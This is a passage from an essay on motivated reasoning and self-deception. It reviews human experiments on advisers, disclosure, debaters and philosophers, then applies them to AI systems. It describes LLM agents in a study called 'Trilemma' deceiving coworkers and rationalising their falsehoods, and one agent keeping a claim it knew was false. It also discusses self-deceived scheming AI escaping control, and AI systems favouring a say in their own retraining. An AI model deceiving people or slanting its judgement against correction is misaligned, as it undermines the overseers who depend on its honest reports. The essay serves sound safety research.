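In a Carnegie Mellon University article about *Bribing the Self*, Saccardo suggested that advisers might deceive themselves less if they learned about commissions later. Some advisers might even choose to wait. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) tested this in experiments with 9,323 participants, who advised clients on two products. Product A is an urn with three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing. Product B is equally likely to be a good urn, with four $2 balls out of five, or a bad one, with only two. The adviser sees one random ball from B and learns which product pays her a 15-cent commission, then recommends one of the products.

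Before the adviser sees the ball, both products are worth $1.20 on average. A $2 ball raises the probability that B is good from 1/2 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

and B's average value to 2/3 × $1.60 + 1/3 × $0.80, or about $1.33. A worthless ball lowers the probability to 1/4 and the value to $1.00. So when the ball points to one product and the commission to the other, following the commission costs the client 13 or 20 cents on average. If the adviser can ignore the ball, though, the products look equally good, and she can take her 15 cents with a clear conscience.

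When choosing the order was free, 45% of ordinary online participants asked to see the ball before the commission, as did 55% of participants who said they worked in finance or law. When getting their preferred order cost money, 30% of advisers would pay to see the ball first and 41% would pay to see the commission first.

Advisers got the order they asked for three-quarters of the time, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia could separate the effect of the order from the kind of adviser who asked for it. When the commission conflicted with the ball, advisers who had asked to see the commission first, and did, were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than advisers who had asked to see the ball first, and did. There was no such gap among advisers who didn't get the order they asked for, which suggests that wanting an excuse led to worse advice only when advisers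 saw the commission first.

One of the paradoxes Mele described is that people who set out to trick themselves should see through the trick. Asking to see the commission first looks like a mild version of such a plan, and it worked. It is less clear how many advisers had a plan, since some may just have been curious about their pay. But when the experimenters reduced what advisers could gain from bias, only 13% asked to see the commission first, which suggests that many saw the advantage.

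Timing may have mattered simply because people pay less attention to whatever they see second. When advisers saw the commission first, their beliefs about B stayed closer to 50–50, even if the ball agreed with their commission and they had no reason to discount it. Advisers discounted unwelcome balls more than welcome ones, but there was only weak evidence that seeing the commission first made this worse.

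Inattention could also explain much of what *Bribing the Self* reports. An adviser who has barely looked at two investments may use the commission as a tie-breaker, and may choose carelessly for herself too. When B is plainly better, a glance is enough, so it no longer matters when she learns about the commission. On this account, the adviser is still sincere and the client still gets bad advice. Whether the error is motivated depends on whether she would have looked harder with nothing to gain, which the order of information alone can't show.

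Judging first does not always restrain people, however. In one experiment in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, 82 students counted bell rings in an unpleasant recording and then, in private, paid themselves from a bowl of coins. Some first had to write down what they thought they should be paid. They took $2.35 on average, compared with $1.03 for the rest, although most people who heard about the plan in advance, including 37 of 40 business students, had predicted that it would curb greed. The researchers think the question had this effect because it felt hypothetical, and a more realistic version reduced the effect. It may also matter that, unlike the advisers who judged first, these students already had a motive when they decided what was fair, because they knew the money would be theirs.

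### Telling the client

Regulators often deal with conflicts of interest by requiring advisers to disclose them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could study it up close. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told about the conflict.

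The advisers may have felt that disclosure made it acceptable to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice. Either way, most of the extra exaggeration was probably deliberate, so the experiment is not about self-deception.

Later findings on disclosure are more mixed. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when clients could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and they gave better advice. Disclosure may therefore do more good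 by discouraging conflicts than by helping clients correct for them.

A conflict of interest is especially hard to correct for when the adviser is sincere. A client who learns about a commission still has to work out how much it biased the advice, and the adviser is little help because she thinks it had no effect. People who know what an AI developer rewarded in training would have the same difficulty working out how much those rewards biased the system's answers.

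### Three conditions for sincere bias

Put together, these experiments suggest that people are most likely to believe their own biased advice under three conditions:

- They have the motive before they make the judgement.
- The evidence leaves room for interpretation.
- They want to think well of themselves.

The evidence is most direct for early motives and room for interpretation, because experimenters varied both but did not vary advisers' self-respect. In RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*, Gneezy says that people justify unethical choices "without feeling bad about themselves", which is plausible but hard to test. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia offer some indirect support. They found that advisers who behaved more ethically in a separate task were more likely to ask to see the ball before learning their commission, as we would expect if they valued their integrity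 and knew that a commission might tempt them.

The bargainers are harder to explain this way, because they had no duty to be impartial and still wrongly predicted what the judge would do. Perhaps they wanted to feel that their demands were fair. But the wish to think well of oneself may be only one of several things that can turn a slanted case into a sincere belief.

An AI system could easily have a motive before it makes a judgement. Most training is over before a user asks anything, so if training rewarded a slant, the slant is already there when the question is asked. The timing design could also work on AI systems, because an experimenter can delay telling a model about its stake in a particular question. But the experimenter can't delay a tendency that training has already produced.

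Arithmetic leaves almost no room for interpretation, but there is a great deal in the question of whether AI systems should have a say in their own retraining. A system answering that question could give slightly too much weight to the interests of those affected and slightly too little to human oversight without any single step of its reasoning looking wrong.

It is doubtful that AI systems want to think well of themselves. Language models often describe themselves as honest, but developers train them to do so, so these descriptions are weak evidence that the models have a self-image they would distort their beliefs to protect. In people, the wish to think well of themselves helps explain why they deceive themselves when they could just lie. An adviser who believes in A can take the dollar and still think of herself as honest. Without such a wish, a system could give the rewarded answer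 while internally representing it as false. Self-deception would then have an advantage over lying only if lying had some other drawback.

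## Why pressure to be honest might produce self-deception

People who lie may get caught. In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that this risk could be why people deceive themselves. He reasoned that if animals often deceive one another, evolution should make them good at spotting deceit. That should in turn favour a degree of self-deception, because people who don't know they are saying something false can't show signs of knowing it.

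Developers want to detect when their AI systems lie and to train them not to. If a system still had a reason to say something false, this training might lead it to believe the falsehood.

### The liar who doesn't know

Trivers's suggestion took up one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He developed it 35 years later with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that people who believe their own falsehoods avoid the signs that can give a liar away. Such people also have less to keep track of, since a liar has to remember both the truth and the story. If the falsehood is discovered, others may punish them less because it looks like an honest mistake. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers appeal to divisions within the mind, such as the one between conscious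 and unconscious memories.

In one of the commentaries printed with their article, *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) finds the theory convincing when there is someone else to fool. But he complains that psychologists also use it to explain things like optimism, where there is no audience. Some say, for instance, that people overrate their chances because doing so motivates them to act.

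Pinker asks why evolution wouldn't just make people bolder. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting at those odds. One kind of mind attempts only ventures with a chance above 50%, so to go ahead it has to delude itself that the chance is, say, 70%. Another kind sees the true figure and attempts anything above 30%. Both go ahead, but the deluded mind now holds a false estimate that could spoil its other decisions. Similarly, someone who always dresses too warmly could fix this by making their thermometer read five degrees too high, but they would eventually leave their plants out in a frost.

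This is a good argument about optimism, but it doesn't help a speaker whose listeners are looking for lies, because changing what one says while leaving the belief alone is lying. Pinker's point about the harm false beliefs do still applies, since that harm grows with the number of decisions that depend on them.

Pinker also insists that self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one distorted, and that the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. He counts anything less as ordinary bias. Mele's account doesn't require a hidden true belief. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory accommodates both views, because it includes biased searches for information, and someone who stops searching early enough never learns the truth. In their reply to the commentaries, *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), they discuss whether two representations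 are necessary, along with nine other questions, and conclude that none of the ten requires major changes to the theory.

A more damaging objection is that people are bad at detecting lies. If so, liars gain little by deceiving themselves. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, says that von Hippel and Trivers provide no evidence that people are good at detecting lies, and that the existing research contradicts them. But most of this research takes place in laboratories, and people may be better at telling when a spouse or a job applicant is lying than when a stranger on a screen is. Even a small risk of discovery could also make self-deception useful if the punishment is severe. Still, the theory depends on how often people detect lies in ordinary life, which is hard to measure.

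Vrij also points out that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) raises a similar difficulty. On most accounts, deceiving others means convincing them of something you don't believe yourself, so someone whose self-deception is complete can't be using it to deceive anyone. This affects how much we should blame the speaker, but the listener ends up with the same false belief either way.

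### Whether believing it helps

If Trivers is right, people should become more confident when they have someone to persuade, and the extra confidence should make them more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both predictions on 288 people in Munich, who took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all participants privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top two of their group, and accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a prize.

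People who expected to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest. Excluding one participant, who estimated 5%, makes the difference statistically insignificant, but a second experiment with 400 people found a somewhat larger gap (60.8% against 54.4%).

To test whether confidence persuades, the experimenters had to change it independently of everything else. They showed each persuader a coloured ball that correctly indicated, three times out of four, whether that person was in the top two. Some people therefore gained or lost confidence through luck alone. Each persuader then met four "employers" in turn and told them, in a single sentence, their own chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to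 0.57. Most of the effect remained after accounting for the stated number, so the persuaders' manner seems to have mattered as well as their words.

The theory also implies that sincerity should help most when listeners are good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some employers a three-minute lesson in lie detection, and confidence gave persuaders no advantage with them. This is weak evidence, because by chance very few persuaders in those sessions saw a misleading ball, which left little random variation in confidence to study. A stronger test would have been useful, since the worry about AI is that better lie detection would make self-deception more useful.

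Other experiments support parts of the theory. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade others, and that the added confidence makes them more persuasive. When participants could find out how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

Weaker evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, asked 73 students at two London universities to predict their own and their classmates' marks on the next assignment, paying £1 for each correct prediction. Nearly all had known their classmates for three weeks at most. Among students with the same actual mark, those who rated themselves higher also tended to get higher ratings from classmates. The correlations were 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for rank within the group,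 and 0.40 and 0.47 about six weeks later.

But a mark on one assignment is a rough measure of ability. A strong student who happened to do badly would count as self-deceived in this study, and classmates who had noticed the student's ability would count as deceived. Students who talk fluently in class may also impress themselves and everyone else.

Debating competitions come closer to a real experiment, because the organisers assign debaters to sides at random and give them only 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Just before speaking, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged across all the survey measures,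 the bias was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies.

The bias was about as strong after debaters had spent an hour hearing both sides, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but not in their confidence. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, as Trivers would predict.

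However, everyone at a debating competition knows that the speakers didn't choose their sides, so they have no lie to hide. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias came partly from debaters putting more effort into arguments for their own side. The bias may arise simply because people spend 15 minutes building a case and then forget to allow for how one-sided their preparation was. If so, an AI system rewarded in training for arguing well could drift towards believing its own arguments even if nobody checked it for lies.

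### From people to AI systems

In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argues that many human biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. He was writing about people, but his explanation doesn't depend on physical signs of lying such as blushing. A language model would be in a similar position if its training penalised lies but still rewarded a particular false conclusion.

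Selection could also produce self-deception, even in AI systems with no desire to look good. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition between companies and countries will act on AI systems somewhat as natural selection acts on living things. Selection can favour a belief. For example, few people who think selling cigarettes is indefensible end up running tobacco companies, so those who run them probably think their work is justified. Similarly, if developers discard systems that lie and keep those that argue persuasively for what customers want to hear, the remaining systems may be sincere but wrong.

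The argument that honesty training could produce self-deception needs four premises:

1. Developers detect and penalise lies often enough to affect how the system turns out.
2. A goal or a reward still favours the false conclusion.
3. Changing the belief is easier than the alternatives, such as telling the truth, losing the goal or learning to lie undetected.
4. The false belief does little damage to the system's performance elsewhere.

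Suppose the true answer scores 0, the favoured answer earns a reward of v, developers detect a lie with probability d and impose a penalty of L, and believing the falsehood lowers the score by c through mistakes on other tasks. A lie then scores v − dL on average, and a sincere falsehood scores v − c. The table uses made-up values of v = 0.2 and L = 1.

| Situation | True answer | Lie | Sincere falsehood |
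|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lie detection (d = 0.05), cheap belief (c = 0.15) | 0 | **0.15** | 0.05 |
| Strong lie detection (d = 0.5), cheap belief (c = 0.15) | 0 | −0.30 | **0.05** |
| Strong lie detection (d = 0.5), costly belief (c = 0.25) | **0** | −0.30 | −0.05 |

When lie detection is weak, a system scores highest by lying. Better detection makes lying a bad option, but the system then scores highest by believing the falsehood, and a larger penalty for lying won't change that. Giving the true answer scores highest only if holding the false belief lowers the score more or the reward for the favoured answer shrinks.

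But training makes a long series of small adjustments rather than comparing all the options and choosing the best, so the result depends heavily on which change is nearest. The premise that belief is the easiest thing to change is therefore the least secure of the four. Saying "no" instead of "yes" may take a much smaller adjustment than revising a belief and everything connected to it. Training might also teach the system to lie in ways that the detector misses. The premise is more plausible for a question like whether AI systems should have a say in their own retraining, where a modest change in how the system weighs the arguments would be enough to change its belief.

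The other premises seem more likely to hold, at least for some questions. Scorers will always have preferences that they don't notice, so training will probably keep rewarding some false conclusions. Pinker's objection about the harm done by a false belief is weaker when few of the system's other tasks depend on that belief. How well developers can detect lies is uncertain, but they have strong reasons to get better at it.

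### Agents that argued their doubts away

*Trilemma*, the study of agents dividing up office work, offers a first look at what happens when a model has both a reason to mislead and a reason not to. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments. One of them has to join him on a task, and both are poorly prepared for the other task. Their agents have instructions not to reveal anything private, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for concrete reasons. An agent can stay honest by declining to explain or by accepting the task with Bob, but it needs a false or misleading reason to argue for the other task without revealing the secret.

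Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. The main results cover 140 agents running on seven models whose visible reasoning the researchers could read in full, and 135 of the agents tried to avoid Bob.

| What the agent did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim after acknowledging that it was false | 20 |
| Made a false claim without acknowledging this | 21 |
| Misled others using only true statements | 66 |
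| Did not deceive | 28 |

Of the 20 agents that acknowledged a claim was false, 18 argued the doubt away before sending the message, and 12 of those 18 came to treat the claim as true. Most of the 41 false claims stretched something real, such as a past project, into a conclusion that other messages contradicted, and only eight were outright inventions. Similarly, in Kunda's account, people believe what they want only if they can build a decent case for it.

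A related experiment shows more directly that the motive made a difference. When Alice wanted to avoid working with Bob, her agent could accept a movable appointment at 4pm, the only time Bob was free, and then use it as an excuse. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in eight of ten runs. When Alice didn't want to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the appointment. So the motive affected what the agents said, but it may not have affected what they believed.

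The standard instruction about confidentiality also led agents to reveal less but deceive more. Without it, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% didn't deceive anyone. With it, 29% revealed this and 20% didn't deceive anyone. Developers who penalise one kind of bad behaviour may likewise get more of another.

The result most relevant to Trivers's theory comes from a version of the task with stricter confidentiality rules, in which the researchers told some agents never to lie on Alice's behalf. False claims were about as common with this instruction as without it (28 of 100 agents against 30). But only 12 of the 28 had first acknowledged that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30. *Trilemma* suggests that the instruction made agents skip doubting the claim instead of making them honest.

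That is what we would expect if pressure to be honest stopped the agents from recognizing their falsehoods but not from stating them. However, the evidence is weak. A difference of this size could be chance, especially as the agents worked in pairs that influenced each other, and the only setting tested was one invented office. An instruction in a prompt is also a poor substitute for a penalty in training, because only the penalty changes the model itself.

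A model's written reasoning also may not show what it believes. An agent ordered never to lie has a reason to leave "this claim is false" out of its reasoning even if it still represents the claim as false. In one run, an agent clearly hadn't deceived itself, since it noticed that a claim it had just posted was false, thought about correcting it, and kept it because it was useful. It admitted this only to Alice.

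The 12 agents that came to agree with their own claims are harder to classify. One could ask them afterwards, when nothing depended on the answer, whether Alice was well suited to the task. A "yes" would be better evidence that their belief had changed, much as Chen and Gesche's advisers stuck with the risky option after their bonus had ended. A sincere "no" would suggest that the agents had only been writing excuses.

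### How much self-deception adds to lying

Even if AI systems deceive themselves, this may not make them much more dangerous. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith holds that a self-deceived schemer differs little from a lying one. There are good reasons for this view. If a system is working to escape human control, it hardly matters whether it privately wants power or has convinced itself that escaping would be best for everyone. Developers can limit its access and watch its actions in either case.

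*Trilemma* makes a similar point about responsibility. Motivated reasoning makes it less clear that an agent meant to deceive, but the consequences are the same. Its example is a UK AI Security Institute incident report in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, explaining away evidence that they were affecting real people on the internet.

Some safeguards, however, work only if the system is lying. A lie detector won't catch a self-deceived system, and offering a reward for confessing won't work if the system thinks it has nothing to confess. Pinker and Mele would disagree about whether such a system keeps some internal trace of the truth.

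Self-deception is also arguably an easier problem to solve than lying. An honest system that had persuaded itself of a bad goal would tell people about the goal if they asked. They could then replace the system or give it less power. A lying system is more dangerous because it can hide its goal until it is too late to do either.

This is convincing when people can recognise a bad conclusion. If a system sincerely decides that it should switch off its own monitoring, its developers can step in without settling any philosophical questions. They can also catch a sincere engineering mistake when the part breaks, or at least learn from it afterwards.

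Suppose a company's policy staff ask an AI system whether such systems should have a say in their own retraining. The system says they should and gives its reasons. The staff can see that this conclusion suits the system, but that doesn't make it false. A worker who complains about unsafe machinery also has a personal interest and may still be right. If the system were lying, it would risk contradicting itself or failing a lie detector. A system that has deceived itself believes its answer, so those checks are less likely to expose the bias.

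The staff could withhold power from any system that reaches a conclusion like this. That may well be the sensible policy, since it would limit the damage if the system is wrong, but it wouldn't help them find the right answer. If they also replaced every system that disagreed with them, they would be selecting for systems that share their opinions. The next adviser might sincerely agree with the staff for reasons that have just as little to do with the truth.

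## Why philosophical questions leave room for distortion

In the first study by Chance and colleagues, two disappointing scores were enough to stop people overrating themselves. Contrary evidence ends many flattering beliefs in this way. An investor who talks herself into buying a bad stock loses money. A mathematician who badly wants a theorem to be true may find that one line of the proof doesn't follow, and a bridge may collapse if its designers believed what they wanted to about its strength.

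Someone with a wrong view about whether AI systems should have a say in their own retraining is unlikely to be corrected by events. A company that gave its systems a say might learn that retraining went more smoothly or took longer, but not whether the systems had been entitled to a say. Under the earlier cost-and-benefit model, even a weak motive can produce a large distortion here, because being wrong does almost no harm to the person who holds the view.

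Philosophers can check whether a formal proof is valid, whether a theory contradicts itself, and whether a definition has counterexamples. But a contradiction usually shows only that one of several beliefs is false, not which one. If the retraining system's conclusion contradicts its view of human oversight, the system can revise that view and keep the conclusion.

### Harder to grade than a forecast

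In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will need to do a lot of philosophy, because they will have to apply ideas such as honesty and manipulation to situations unlike any that people have faced. He compares this with other work that is hard to check, such as forecasting and arguing that a new AI system is safe. Nobody in 2025 could check a forecast about 2027, and releasing a new system to test whether it will kill everyone would be too dangerous. But people can practise on easier cases, by scoring a forecaster's shorter-term predictions or seeing how well similar safety arguments held up for systems that could do little harm. Carlsmith thinks this kind of feedback never comes in philosophy, and especially in ethics, since finding out what philosophers have come to agree on doesn't show whether they are right.

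Ethics also has easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. People agree on these partly because they have little motive to answer differently. A system could answer all of them correctly and still be biased on a question where it has a stake.

Carlsmith also separates being able to do good philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability more or less by default, since they will know better than we do how thoughtful people would extend their ethics to a new case. He worries more about whether they will reason that way themselves. The retraining system might write an excellent essay on each side of the question and then weigh the two sides unfairly when asked for its own verdict. A philosophy exam might not reveal this, because it would mostly test the system's ability.

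Carlsmith uses "good philosophy" to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether questions such as the ethics of using pigs in medical experiments have a single correct answer. If a motive changed the adviser's answer, the staff have not received the advice they asked for. This holds even if the question has no single correct answer, though it may then seem odd to call the answer distorted.

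He worries about philosophical mistakes that become permanent. For example, a policy of giving AI systems a say in their retraining might be easy to reverse in its first year and much harder later, if the systems used their say to defend it. He doesn't think every philosophical mistake is a disaster, because people make them all the time and carry on, and a system can often ask humans what they think.

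### Twenty small nudges

Small mistakes can add up to a large distortion. Suppose the system starts out undecided about the retraining question and then weighs twenty independent considerations. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 equal a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 equal 75%. Each consideration multiplies the odds by a factor above 1 if it supports the claim and below 1 if it counts against it.

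Say that ten considerations each double the odds that AI systems should have a say, and ten each halve them. They balance exactly:

2¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ = 1

Now suppose a motive leads the system to weigh every consideration 1.2 times too favourably. The factors of 2 become 2.4, and the factors of 0.5 become 0.6:

2.4¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ = 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

The odds are now about 38 to 1, so the system assigns a 97% probability to an answer that should have 50%. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the slant and the number of considerations.

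| Each consideration weighed too favourably by | 4 considerations | 10 considerations | 20 considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 55% | 62% | 73% |
| 1.1 times | 59% | 72% | 87% |
| 1.2 times | 67% | 86% | 97% |

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) point out in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* that someone who is slightly biased on each of many questions can end up with a very different position from the one they would have reached without the bias. Philosophy offers many chances for this to happen, because a thinker has to judge how plausible a premise is, whether an objection is serious, which experts deserve a hearing, and how far to trust a first impression. People mostly make these judgements without noticing.

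A reader who checks the system's reasoning one step at a time may find nothing to object to. Starting from even odds, a fair reading of the first supporting consideration raises the system's confidence to 67%, and a slanted reading raises it to 71%. Two careful philosophers could easily differ by more than that. The errors add up because they go the same way on all twenty considerations; if ten went each way, they would cancel out. To notice the pattern, the reader would have to weigh all twenty independently and compare the totals, and a reader with the same slant as the system would still miss it.

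One good test would be far more informative than this kind of reading. Suppose an experiment could settle the retraining question, and its result was 100 times as likely if the right answer was no as if it was yes. The system's odds on yes would fall from 38 to 1 to about 0.38 to 1, a probability of 28%. Even if the system also weighed this result 1.2 times too favourably towards yes, the probability would be only 32%. The slant has little effect here because it applies to one decisive piece of evidence instead of compounding over twenty judgements.

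The calculation changes if the considerations overlap. Suppose the twenty are really four points, two on each side, each worded five different ways. If the system notices this, the slant applies only four times, and a slant of 1.2 makes it 67% sure instead of 97%. But a motive can also affect the system's judgement of which considerations overlap. Suppose all twenty are independent and the system weighs each one correctly, but it counts the ten unwelcome ones as five points made twice. The odds are then 2¹⁰ × 0.5⁵, or 32 to 1, and the system is again 97% sure.

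Considerations can also build on each other, so that one early mistake affects everything after it. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, Dana receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill, keeps it, and persuades herself that this was fine. Later she sees Julio keep extra change at a café and reasons that he did nothing wrong, since his case is not relevantly different from hers. She has nothing to gain from this conclusion, and it follows from her first one, so someone who examined only her reasoning about Julio would find no bias. If a language model had picked up a slanted premise in training, its visible reasoning might likewise show no bias.

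Nobody really forms opinions by multiplying twenty factors, and a sensible adviser who reached 97% confidence on a question that divides thoughtful people ought to suspect a mistake. That suspicion would help correct the adviser's confidence more than the conclusion, since an adviser who cautiously cut the figure to 70% would still give the staff the same answer.

### What philosophers do with the room

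In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether trained philosophers resist irrelevant influences on their judgement, as one might expect them to. They used several kinds of moral puzzle, including the trolley problem. In the "Switch" case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the "Push" case, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, whichever case they see first. But people who see Switch first tend to approve of diverting the boxcar, while those who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the diversion too.

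The order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as anyone else. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 54% of philosophers judged Switch and Push equivalent when Switch came first, and 73% when Push came first. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

The order of the scenarios also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. When the experimenters ordered two pairs of scenarios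 to influence answers in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Non-philosophers' opinions of the doctrine didn't vary with the order in this way, perhaps because many didn't see how the doctrine related to the cases.

In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

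Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described how many would be saved, 32% did. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. The wording didn't have the same effect on the second scenario the philosophers saw, where their answers moved closer to an even split. This counts against the defense that they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since that reading should have affected both scenarios equally.

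However, the order of the trolley cases no longer affected what philosophers thought of the doctrine of double effect. 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing the other case first. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the first experiment, too few to show whether the original result was a fluke. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) points out that researchers had tested only a handful of such effects on moral philosophers, so it was still unclear how much their expertise helps.

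Nearly all of this is evidence that philosophers' judgments are unstable, not that they are motivated. No philosopher gains by approving of the diversion when the cases come in one order and condemning it when they come in the other. The double-effect result comes closer to showing motivated reasoning, because the choice of principle looks like a rationalisation of the verdict. A wish to seem consistent may have contributed. But the verdict itself served nobody's interests, and the double-effect result is the one that didn't replicate.

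Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) argue that rationalisation, like a crime, needs a motive and an opportunity, and that philosophy provides plenty of both. People have a motive because they want their moral views to suit their religion, politics or self-image, and because some conclusions would oblige them to change how they live. In their longer paper, Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer Immanuel Kant as a possible case. Kant, one of the most respected moral philosophers in history, argued that women and servants should not vote, and that the law need not protect children born outside marriage. His prejudices may have come first and his arguments second, though Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that this is speculation.

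Schwitzgebel and Ellis also cite an experiment that could have provided evidence of philosophers making excuses for themselves. If ethicists were especially good at adjusting their principles to suit their conduct, their stated opinions should have matched their behaviour more closely than other professors' did. The match was about equally weak in all the groups. Schwitzgebel and Ellis infer that the groups rationalised at about the same rate. But opinions and behaviour would also match to some degree if people simply acted on their principles, so the result doesn't show how much anyone rationalised.

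Some evidence points the other way. Some philosophers have accepted Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, and presumably few of them hoped to be convinced. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also rely partly on Dan Kahan's findings about ability and bias, which later replications have put in doubt. They do apply the worry to themselves, joking that they have reviewed their own reasoning and are sure their preferences did not affect it.

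There is little direct evidence that motives distort the judgements of professional philosophers. The evidence of instability still matters, because a judgement that changes with the wording of a question would also be easy for a motive to shift. It also matters to anyone who hopes that human experts will correct an AI adviser. Carlsmith imagines a system that wants to ask people whether some way of influencing them would be manipulative, but can foresee that they will say yes to one phrasing and no to another. The disease scenario suggests that this could happen even if the system asked philosophers.

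### Whether general skill carries over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Humans know many things that they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they have receded beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. Evolution didn't reward our ancestors for getting such questions right, but it made them better at reasoning in general, and this turned out to work for philosophy as well. The same could happen with AI systems, especially if developers deliberately train them to think clearly about philosophy.

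Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that such systems would probably get closer than humans even if they didn't fully succeed. The essay also discusses Carl Shulman's plan to choose systems by their record on questions that can be checked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started from the wrong intuitions would still be wrong.

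Our knowledge of distant stars is a good answer to anyone who thinks that we can know only what we can test, but a weaker answer to the worry about motives. Hardly anyone has a reason to want distant stars to vanish, so the example shows only that people can reason well about untestable questions when nothing is at stake. Kant's example is less comforting, because his superb general reasoning doesn't seem to have helped him much on the question of who should vote.

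An AI system could reason very well but be biased on questions about the interests of AI systems. The bias would not affect how it diagnoses a patient, writes a program or predicts an election, so its excellent results in those areas would be no evidence that its advice on retraining is fair. Practice in those areas would not correct the bias either, because the bias would never cause a mistake there.

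A model can be slanted on some topics and not others if training treats those topics differently. If the people scoring its answers reward accuracy in medicine but reward conclusions they like in ethics, the model can learn to do both. If it uses the same habits of thought for everything, learning to weigh evidence fairly in medicine does seem likely to reduce general faults in its ethical reasoning, such as paying too much attention to whichever argument comes first. General skill is therefore a reason to expect less distortion overall, but not to expect none where there is a motive.

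Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, that the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Fin Moorhouse, who conducted Forethought's interview about the proposal, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. One difficulty is that, in the example of the twenty considerations, a grader who marked each step for quality would give the slanted answer a high score, and the next generation might learn to reason in the same way.

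### Without an account of good philosophy

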